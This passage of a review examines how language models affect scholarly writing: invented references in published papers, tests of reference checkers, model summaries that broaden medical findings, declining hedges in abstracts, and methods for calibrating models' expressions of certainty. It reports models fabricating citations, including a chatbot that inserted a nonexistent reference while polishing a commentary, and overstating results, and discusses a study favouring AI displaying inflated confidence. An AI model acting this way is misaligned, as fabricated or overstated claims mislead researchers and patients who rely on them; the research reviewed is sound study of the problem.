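Computing education, a smaller field, has seen a similar rise in invented references. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2027), a paper for a conference in that field next February, Denny, Barbre and colleagues checked the conference's earlier proceedings. They confirmed 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. They also examined 828 references that seemed to list the wrong authors for computing papers. In 229 of these, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's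 database was wrong.

Several free programs now offer to check a reference list. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Thirty-three had a serious problem, such as a title that doesn't exist or the wrong authors, and the other 71 were sound.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
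| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most cautious program flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. The test used only three documents, all with known problems, so the programs may do better on an ordinary paper. For an author checking 40 references before submission, 20 false alarms are a nuisance but manageable. An editor who rejected papers because of these flags would treat many honest authors unfairly.

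A valid identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real. Two of the fabricated references that İlter found had the correct arXiv number of a real paper. One gave the number for Self-Refine, a well-known paper on language models, but listed authors who hadn't written it and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only checks whether the number leads to a paper would accept this reference.

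### What authors, moderators and editors catch

Several people have a chance to catch an invented reference before it reaches a journal's readers. The author is the first, but even an author who knows about the problem can still miss one. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview in Chinese, that he began the audit after a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary added a reference to a paper that didn't exist. He had checked the references himself and missed it, but a journal editor noticed.

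Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were probably invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't check reference lists, so the papers they rejected were probably poor in other ways too. But because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through.

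Peer review removes few of the rest. The same study checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure may overstate how often reviewers miss an invented reference, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the indexes, and reviewers would have no reason to object to those.

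Publishers rarely correct invented references after publication. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Some of the invented references had already spread to other papers, including systematic reviews that inform patient care. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial by a higher education journal's own editors in which at least nine of the 31 references were to articles that don't exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

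Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. They also cite a *Nature* report that researchers who use invented references now face a ban from arXiv.

### Audits of papers and the accuracy of current models

These audits measure the invented references that remain after people have used a model, checked some of its output and added references of their own, not how often a current model invents one. Zhao and colleagues review studies in which researchers asked models directly for references between 2023 and 2025, and 19.9% to 91.4% of the results were invented. The rate in published papers is far lower because most references still don't come from a model and because authors catch some of the invented ones.

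The models behind these figures are also old. A biomedical paper that appeared in February 2026 was probably submitted in the second half of 2025, and its authors may have used a free or outdated chatbot. The best models of late 2026 make fewer errors.

Better models may not reduce the number of invented references in the literature, because the total also depends on how much people use them. Suppose models supply 2% of all references, invent 20% of those, and authors catch half of the inventions. Then 0.2% of published references are invented. If models later supply 20% of references and invent only 3% of those, and authors still catch half, the rate rises to 0.3%. Something like this may explain why Zhao and colleagues found no sign of a plateau by August 2025, when many chatbots could already search the web.

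The audits also don't check whether cited papers support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues think that real papers cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones. This was already a problem before language models. CIDRAP cites systematic reviews that found errors of some kind in about a quarter of references in medical journals, and Denny and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that computing education researchers sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of papers they cited. To show how much models have added to the problem, an audit would have to compare each sentence with its source, in papers from before and after ChatGPT, which would be too much work to do by hand.

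### Broader claims in summaries

Summaries are a good test of whether models represent a source fairly, because the model has the source in front of it and a researcher can compare the summary with the source. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), producing 4,900 summaries.

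They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader than the original did:

- It can drop the quantity or group, so that "most of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
- It can change the past tense to the present, which turns a report about one study into a general statement.
- It can turn a description into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at two doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks compared with a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

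The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad claim. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
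| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad claims more common in every model here except Claude, and nearly doubled their odds across the models tested. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The effect is unfortunate because people who ask for an accurate summary will probably trust it more.

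Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but they may still have been less careful. Broad claims appeared in 40% of the summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twice the rate in the abstracts, and the difference only just missed statistical significance.

The study's best-known figure comes from a comparison with human summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad claim, which does not mean they were 4.85 times as likely to contain one. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad claim, about 68% of the models' summaries would, or a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

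The measure is stricter than most readers would be. People writing in English often summarise a finding in the present tense, and a reader may find "surgery is associated with a lower risk" no broader than "surgery was associated with a lower risk". Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were false or how readers understood them. The most worrying change, adding advice that the original had not given, was rare in the four older models for which they report it. It appeared in at most 3% of summaries after a simple request. The most common change was dropping the quantity or group.

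*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely one. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, a common setting for chatbots, but most people who use a chatbot's website can't change the temperature.

All ten models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Queen and Zou found that most published effects had weakened or disappeared in newer models. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, however, several of the newer models made broad claims more often than the older ones, so progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee better summaries. They suspect preference training is partly responsible, because judges may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable.

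A model can also overstate a finding while summarising its source faithfully, if the source is only an abstract. Many articles are behind paywalls, but their abstracts are free. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS model rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section made the weakest claim. In the other two, from the humanities and social sciences, the sections made about equally strong claims. A model that has read only the abstract would miss the caution in the discussion. Thelwall relied on a single model's ratings and did not test what models say about an article after reading only its abstract.

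### Hedges in published abstracts

If models remove qualifications when they rewrite research, hedges should become less common in published papers. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from four machine learning conferences before and after ChatGPT's release. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. With an average abstract of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per thousand.

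Jang and colleagues argue that models stripping out hedges is a more likely explanation for the decline than a change in the field's customs, which would also have made assertive words more common. This argument is weak because authors could become less cautious without using "demonstrate" more often, and the study did not compare papers written with and without a model. Hedging was also declining in *Science* before ChatGPT, according to a study of articles from 1997 to 2021 that Thelwall cites.

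A simple comparison of before and after can't separate a new decline from an old one. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, deal with this by estimating the earlier trend and testing whether it changed. They used 638,937 abstracts from medRxiv, a medical preprint archive, and from three areas of arXiv. For each feature of the writing, they fitted the equation

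*y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I* + β₃*T*

*y* is the feature's average in month *t*. *I* is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and *T* counts the months since then. β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. If hedging had been rising by 0.10 per thousand words a year and then rose by only 0.04, β₃ would be −0.06 a year, even though hedges were still becoming more common.

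The trend in hedging shifted downwards in all three areas of arXiv but upwards in medRxiv. The shifts are in standard deviations of the monthly averages before November 2022:

| Collection | Change in the yearly trend |
|---|---|
| arXiv, artificial intelligence | −1.31 |
| arXiv, statistics | −0.98 |
| arXiv, quantitative biology | −0.56 |
| medRxiv | +0.81 |

Hubarava and Ineichen do not attribute these shifts to language models, and they conclude that there was no universal move towards more assertive writing. In medRxiv and in statistics, words that express certainty (boosters) also became more common than expected from the earlier trend, so medical authors seem to have used more hedges as well as more boosters. The medRxiv result is less certain because the archive opened in June 2019, and most of the period that defines its earlier trend fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical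 preprints were not typical.

Jang's result therefore holds for machine learning and perhaps neighbouring fields, but not for science as a whole. Models' hedging varies with the task, and medical authors may ask for something different or put the hedges back, which could explain the difference between fields.

### Why a missing qualification is harder to catch

Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in a 12-week trial of 300 adults under 60, and a chatbot writes, "The drug lowers blood pressure", with a link to the paper. The sentence overstates the finding, and a 75-year-old could rely on it even though the trial included no one that old. The paper exists and is on the topic, so most readers would say that it supports the sentence.

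A reader who suspects that a reference is invented can search for it and find nothing. A missing qualification is harder to detect because nothing in the summary shows that it was left out. To notice a missing age limit, for example, a reader has to open the paper, find the limit and realise that it matters. That takes some knowledge of medicine, because every summary leaves things out and most omissions, such as the name of the hospital, do no harm.

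Hedging doesn't make an overly broad claim easier to spot. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broad claims contained words such as "suggests" and "may". "The drug may lower blood pressure" sounds careful but still doesn't mention age. The "may" could also mislead by casting doubt on a result that was clear for the people in the trial.

Software can also miss broadened claims. Jang and colleagues had five models write both an abstract and a one-sentence summary of each paper, then used another program to check whether the two conflicted. It found a contradiction in at most 0.4% of cases. But "the drug lowers blood pressure" doesn't contradict "the drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 60", so a check for contradictions would miss the broader claim. The program labeled 4.5% to 10.2% of summaries as neither following from the abstract nor contradicting it, and these may include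 some broadened claims.

Counting over time is less useful for overstated findings than for invented references. Researchers can search a database to show that a paper doesn't exist, but they have no similar record of how many qualifications a finding needs. If hedges become less common in a field, its authors may be overstating their results, or they may have cut unnecessary phrases.

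## Matching words of certainty to the chance of being right

Counting hedges can't show whether they fall on the claims that most need them. To find out, researchers compare how confident a text sounds with how often its claims prove true. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. *Linguistic calibration* applies the same test to words, using the probabilities that readers take the words to mean. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, about 70% of a writer's "probably" claims should be true. (Kalai and colleagues' theorem uses "calibrated" differently, for a model whose output matches the frequencies of real text.)

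### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort claims into groups by how confident they sound and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of true claims. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of claims in group *i* and *N* is the total. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims:

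| Wording | Claims | Probability readers take from it | True claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 40 | 95% | 32 (80%) | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 60 | 70% | 39 (65%) | 0.05 |

The error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09, so readers are on average nine percentage points too confident. Two-thirds of the error comes from the flat statements, which are true more often than the "probably" claims, but not by as much as their wording suggests.

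Of the 100 claims, 71 are true. If the chatbot attached a phrase that readers take to mean 71% to every claim, its calibration error would fall to zero, but readers couldn't tell which claims to check. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* about a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

### The Brier score

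A good style therefore also has to separate likely claims from unlikely ones. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes account of both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A false claim scores 0.90 if readers take it to be 95% likely, but only 0.49 if they take it to be 70% likely. Over many claims, a writer gets the lowest score by stating the true probabilities.

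Many studies also report a measure of separation alone, known as AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim sounds more confident than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the wording doesn't help readers tell true claims from false ones. The table compares four ways of writing the same 100 claims:

| Style | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
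|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.09 | 0.211 | 0.59 |
| One phrase for every claim, meaning 71% | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| Same two groups, in words meaning 80% and 65% | 0 | 0.201 | 0.59 |
| Better groups: 60 claims at 95% (57 true), 40 at 35% (14 true) | 0 | 0.120 | 0.85 |

The single phrase gets a slightly better Brier score than the original wording, because the original's overconfidence hurts the score more than its weak sorting helps. Keeping the same two groups but choosing words that match each group's accuracy corrects the overconfidence. Better groups improve the score by far the most, but forming them requires better information about which claims are doubtful, which new wording can't give the chatbot.

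### Confidence, truth and the reader's decision

The certainty a model expresses can match its own confidence, the accuracy of its claims, or the needs of a reader who has to make a decision. *Faithfulness* usually means a match with the model's internal confidence, which researchers often estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. *Calibration* is how closely the expressed certainty matches how often the claims are true.

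Band and colleagues took the reader's decisions into account by calling a long text linguistically calibrated if its readers can then give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. For example, a doctor who might start the wrong treatment after reading a confident wrong diagnosis could order another test if the text instead said that the diagnosis was 60% likely and that two other conditions were possible.

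These aims can conflict. Suppose a model is 60% confident in a diagnosis, but such diagnoses are right 80% of the time. The doctor averages the model's figure with her own guess of 50%, which adds no information. Treatment is worthwhile if the diagnosis is more than 70% likely to be right.

| Aim | Confidence the model states | Doctor's estimate | Does she treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model's own confidence | 60% | 55% | No |
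| Match how often it is right | 80% | 65% | No |
| Lead to the better decision | 95% | 72.5% | Yes |

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data on how people respond to AI advice to work out how much confidence an AI should display. In experiments with hundreds of people, showing the AI as more confident than it was improved people's final predictions, even when the AI's original confidence was well calibrated.

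Exaggeration helps only people who give the advice too little weight. Kim and colleagues' participants gave an AI's answers too much weight and accepted too many wrong ones. People who notice the exaggeration may also start to discount the advice more. For a chatbot with many kinds of users, calibration seems safer.

### From phrases to probabilities

To calculate any of these scores for words, researchers need a number for each phrase. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three common ways to get one: use people's ratings, learn a value from a small set of examples, or ask another language model to interpret the phrase in context.

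*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings from earlier psychology studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. "Very likely" has a value of 85%, "likely" 66% and "toss-up" 50%. If a sentence contains several such phrases, the paper averages their values, because earlier research found that listeners tend to do the same.

An average can hide strong disagreement. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a review of 20 older studies in which people took "possible" to mean a chance of about 37% on average. Most people had given values near either zero or 50%, so the average describes few of them.

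For this reason, some mappings give each phrase a distribution of probabilities. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), which covers both radiologists and language models, contrasts "Maybe" with "Exactly Equal Probability". Both can mean about 50%, but readers of "Maybe" may have a much wider range of values in mind. A common choice is the *Beta distribution*, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β makes it narrower. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from 14% to 86% when both parameters are 2, and from 42% to 58% when both are 50.

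Surrounding words also matter, so Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected ratings of whole sentences. Four language models wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and five online workers rated each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100. Tao and colleagues used some of the ratings to train a small program to score sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 when they asked it directly for a score.

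Those 7 points probably understate the difficulty. Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average for each intended level of confidence, about a quarter of the 50,000 they collected. This removed careless answers but must also have removed some honest disagreement. They accept that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%.

Duan and colleagues also learned values from the answers of particular models. Their method, VOCAL, adjusts each phrase's value until the values best predict which answers are correct. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions:

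| Phrase | People's average | Value learned for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The exact figures deserve little weight. Duan and colleagues warn that values for rare phrases are unstable, and a value of 0% for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word, which is hard to believe. The order is more interesting, since "I think" predicted a correct answer better than "very likely" did. Software can use such a table to decide which of GPT-4o's answers to check, but the table doesn't help ordinary readers, who will still take "very likely" to mean about 85%.

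### Rewriting an answer's hedges

A program can instead change the words to suit the reader. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in several steps, here with an invented example:

1. **Measure agreement.** The model answers the same question 20 times, and the program groups answers with the same meaning. If the largest group has 14 answers, the confidence is a Beta distribution with α = 14 and β = 6, which has an average of 70%.
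2. **Correct the average.** The program uses questions with known answers to learn how far agreement overstates accuracy. If answers with 70% agreement were right only half the time, it lowers the average to 50% but keeps the total α + β at 20.
3. **Find suitable phrases.** From a list of hedges, each with its own distribution, the program picks the 30 with the closest averages, then the five whose whole distributions are most similar.
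4. **Rewrite.** A language model rewrites the answer with the help of those five phrases.

The correction in the second step is called Platt scaling. It replaces an average μ with

μ′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* × ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + *b*))

and chooses *w* and *b* to fit the known answers. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.85, for instance, 70% becomes 50%.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. When the method used agreement between answers to measure confidence, it reduced calibration error by an average of 50% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and 45% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Corrections learned on one test reduced the error on the others by 30 to 62%. The method also did better than telling a model to hedge, and better than giving the rewriting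 model the target distribution without a list of phrases.

Three small language models served as the readers in these results. They rated the phrases on the list and then the rewritten answers, so the method may be fitted to how these particular models interpret wording. Yeh and colleagues did compare the models' ratings with the human ones from Tao's dataset, but a test with people reading the rewritten answers would be more convincing. Asking every question 20 times also takes a lot of computation.

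### Training a model to hedge

Training can teach a model to choose its own hedges. Band and colleagues did this in two stages with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They first had it write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarised these paragraphs and stated a confidence for each claim. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary stated it with high confidence. They trained Llama to write like the summaries.

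In the second stage, a simulated reader used Llama's text to answer a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A probability of 60% gives a reward of −0.51, while 10% gives −2.30. Both a confident mistake and a vague text that leaves the reader guessing therefore greatly reduce the reward.

The trained model was at least as accurate as a version trained only for accuracy, and much better calibrated. This held for both human and simulated readers. But the readers were told to ignore anything they already knew, so the test doesn't cover people like the doctor who averages the model's confidence with her own guess.

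Tao and colleagues used a simpler method on Qwen3 8B. They measured how well its answers agreed with each other, then trained it on example sentences with a matching level of confidence. On NQ-Open, a set of general questions, calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions, calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

A model can also become more reliable by making its claims less specific. "Born in the 1940s" is more likely to be correct than "born in 1949", and a reader can still check it, unlike a statement that "the picture is complex". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method for trading specificity for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues' models seem to have learned something similar without explicit instruction, since they made more claims that were imprecise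 but correct.

### Do models' uncertainty words track their confidence?

Strong models handle uncertainty words well in isolation but much less well when they describe their own answers. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to give a probability for each of 11 phrases. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. If a model used "possible" for claims with a 51% chance of being true, readers would underestimate that chance, even if the model's internal probabilities were accurate.

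Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and later asked what number the phrase meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Mistral 7B the difference was 27 points, slightly worse than the 25 it would get by always answering 50.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities, such as the chance of a flood. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases a model never uses. GPT-5.4 scored highest on likelihood, at 0.96, followed by Qwen3 32B at 0.78. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored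 above 0.40.

The uncertainty scores may be too low. Even the most scattered predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible model might never choose "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

In both of these tests, the researchers supplied the phrase or the number. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied the words that 13 models used in their own answers to 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the share of its other answers that didn't contradict it, and averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think". A model that used "perhaps" for claims with almost complete confidence could still pass the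 test if it did so consistently.

The models were fairly consistent within one set of questions but less so across sets. The table shows how far a phrase's average confidence was, on average, from the model's confidence in new sentences that used it:

| Model | New questions from the same set | Questions from other sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
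| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks the most consistent, but nearly all its phrases went with the same level of confidence. A reader therefore can't learn much from which phrase the model uses, just as if it attached a phrase meaning 71% to every claim.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across question sets, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3 32B, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left these sentences out. Its hedges separated doubtful answers from confident ones, but the choice of hedge gave little information that held across question sets.

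Tao and colleagues compared hedges with the truth instead of with the model's confidence. They asked models SimpleQA questions with no special instructions, then asked again with an instruction to hedge when unsure:

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
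| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Claude Sonnet 4 evidently had useful information about which of its answers were doubtful but seldom expressed it until asked. GPT-5 hardly changed, though it hedged better when it had more time to reason. The ECE figures exclude questions a model declined to answer, so some of the improvement may come from models declining the hardest ones.

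SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and the errors were generally smaller on easier questions. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Long texts

Most of this research uses questions with one short answer, but a paragraph of scholarly prose may contain a date, a measurement and a causal claim, each with a different chance of being right. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a true-or-false test doesn't suit long answers, because they can be partly correct.

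Scoring whole paragraphs can also hide badly placed hedges. Suppose every paragraph has two claims. The writer states the first flatly, so readers take it to be 95% likely, but it is true only half the time. The second has a hedge that readers take to mean 50%, but it is true 95% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 72.5%, so the paragraphs look perfectly calibrated, even though readers' confidence in each claim is off by 45 percentage points.

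Researchers therefore split long answers into single claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that has GPT-4o mini rewrite an answer as claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. A second system, which may search the web, checks each claim and assigns it a confidence level. The program can then look for more evidence on the doubtful claims or pass them to a person.

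A program that gives one score for the whole answer can use the average or the minimum of the confidences in its claims. If an answer has four claims at 99% and one at 50%, the average is 89%, which sounds reassuring, while the minimum is 50%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 48%. Readers can't work out from either score which claim to check, so confidence is more useful when it appears next to each claim.

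A model's internal probabilities can also become less reliable as it writes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured calibration at different points in long answers to tasks with known solutions. The calibration error of the raw probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end, as the model built on more of its own text. With some standard corrections, the error instead started high and dropped quickly. Hedges based only on the raw probabilities would be least reliable near the end of a long answer.

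Readers can also be unsure how much of a sentence a hedge covers. In "He probably joined the team in 1990 and designed its first winning car", a reader may apply "probably" to the date, the car or both. Studies often avoid the problem. Liu and Cohan, for example, told models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences that had more.

Band and colleagues trained their model only on trivia questions, then tested it on writing short biographies of 500 people, a task that involves many claims. Another model split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The trained model was clearly better calibrated than models trained only for accuracy, which suggests that calibration learned from trivia questions carries over to long texts.

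The biographies are awkward to read, however. In one about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, nearly every sentence has a percentage or a phrase such as "I am certain". The model was 90% confident that Byrne had won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism. One such mistake is consistent with good calibration, since one in ten claims made with 90% confidence should be false, but a reader who sees only this biography can't tell whether the model's percentages are reliable.

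*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims as it reasons, with a percentage confidence for each. It then uses those figures to decide which claims to include in the answer, and leaves out most of the figures themselves. This makes the prose smoother and reduces errors, but readers never see the doubtful claims, some of which are true.

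## What a calibrated scholarly passage would look like

References, technical terms and a firm tone affect readers' confidence, as hedges do, so a writer can calibrate them too. A calibrated writer cites a source only after reading it and confirming that it supports the sentence, uses a technical term only where it makes the claim more precise, and keeps the tone no firmer than the evidence justifies. Overconfidence in citations can be calculated in the same way as for "probably". If readers assume that 95% of a chatbot's citations support its sentences and only 70% do, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points.

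Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers already have written rules for part of calibrated writing, mainly for which words to use to express certainty and how to explain the evidence behind them.

### Rules for climate, intelligence and medical reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has its authors use two scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines *likelihood* as the probability of an outcome and *confidence* as a judgement of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can be very confident of that figure. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with very low confidence. IPCC authors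 should not write "about as likely as not" when they simply don't know.

The wording becomes more precise as the evidence improves. Authors who know only whether something will rise or fall give a level of confidence if they can, while those who can estimate a range may add a probability. If the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact. They also write a "traceable account" of the evidence for each key finding so that readers can see the reasons for the rating.

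US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Analysts choose from seven levels of likelihood and should explain what causes their uncertainty. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. They should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and they should write clearly enough that someone can later check whether they were right.

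Medical reviewers often use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five grounds for a rating: flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that only indirectly answers the question, imprecise estimates and signs that some results went unpublished. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, turned the ratings into standard sentences, shown here for a treatment X that might prevent falls:

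| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction in falls | X reduces falls slightly |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction in falls | X probably reduces falls slightly |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction in falls | X may reduce falls slightly |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on falls | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on falls |

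Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, uses sentences like these. One of its groups, Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017), also has a sentence for outcomes that no study measured.

Even specialists disagree about which words should express uncertainty. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people who write or use medical reviews. At least half rejected "likely", "appears" and "suggests" for low-certainty evidence, and some said that "appears" sounded supernatural. Others objected that "may" could mean "may or may not". Respondents also preferred "the evidence is uncertain" to "we are uncertain", which readers could misinterpret. The preferred wording is unsuitable for a chatbot that, unlike the reviewers, hasn't read all the studies.

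The same words also have different official meanings:

| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while IPCC reports call it "about as likely as not". GRADE uses "likely" to mean moderate certainty, without giving a probability. Language models learn from text that follows each of these conventions, but far more of their training text follows none of them.

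People don't always follow the rules either. National Intelligence University (2024) reports that agencies have struggled with ICD 203 because it never defined its confidence levels. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the seven-step scale. The analyst proposes four steps instead.

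### How readers interpret the scales

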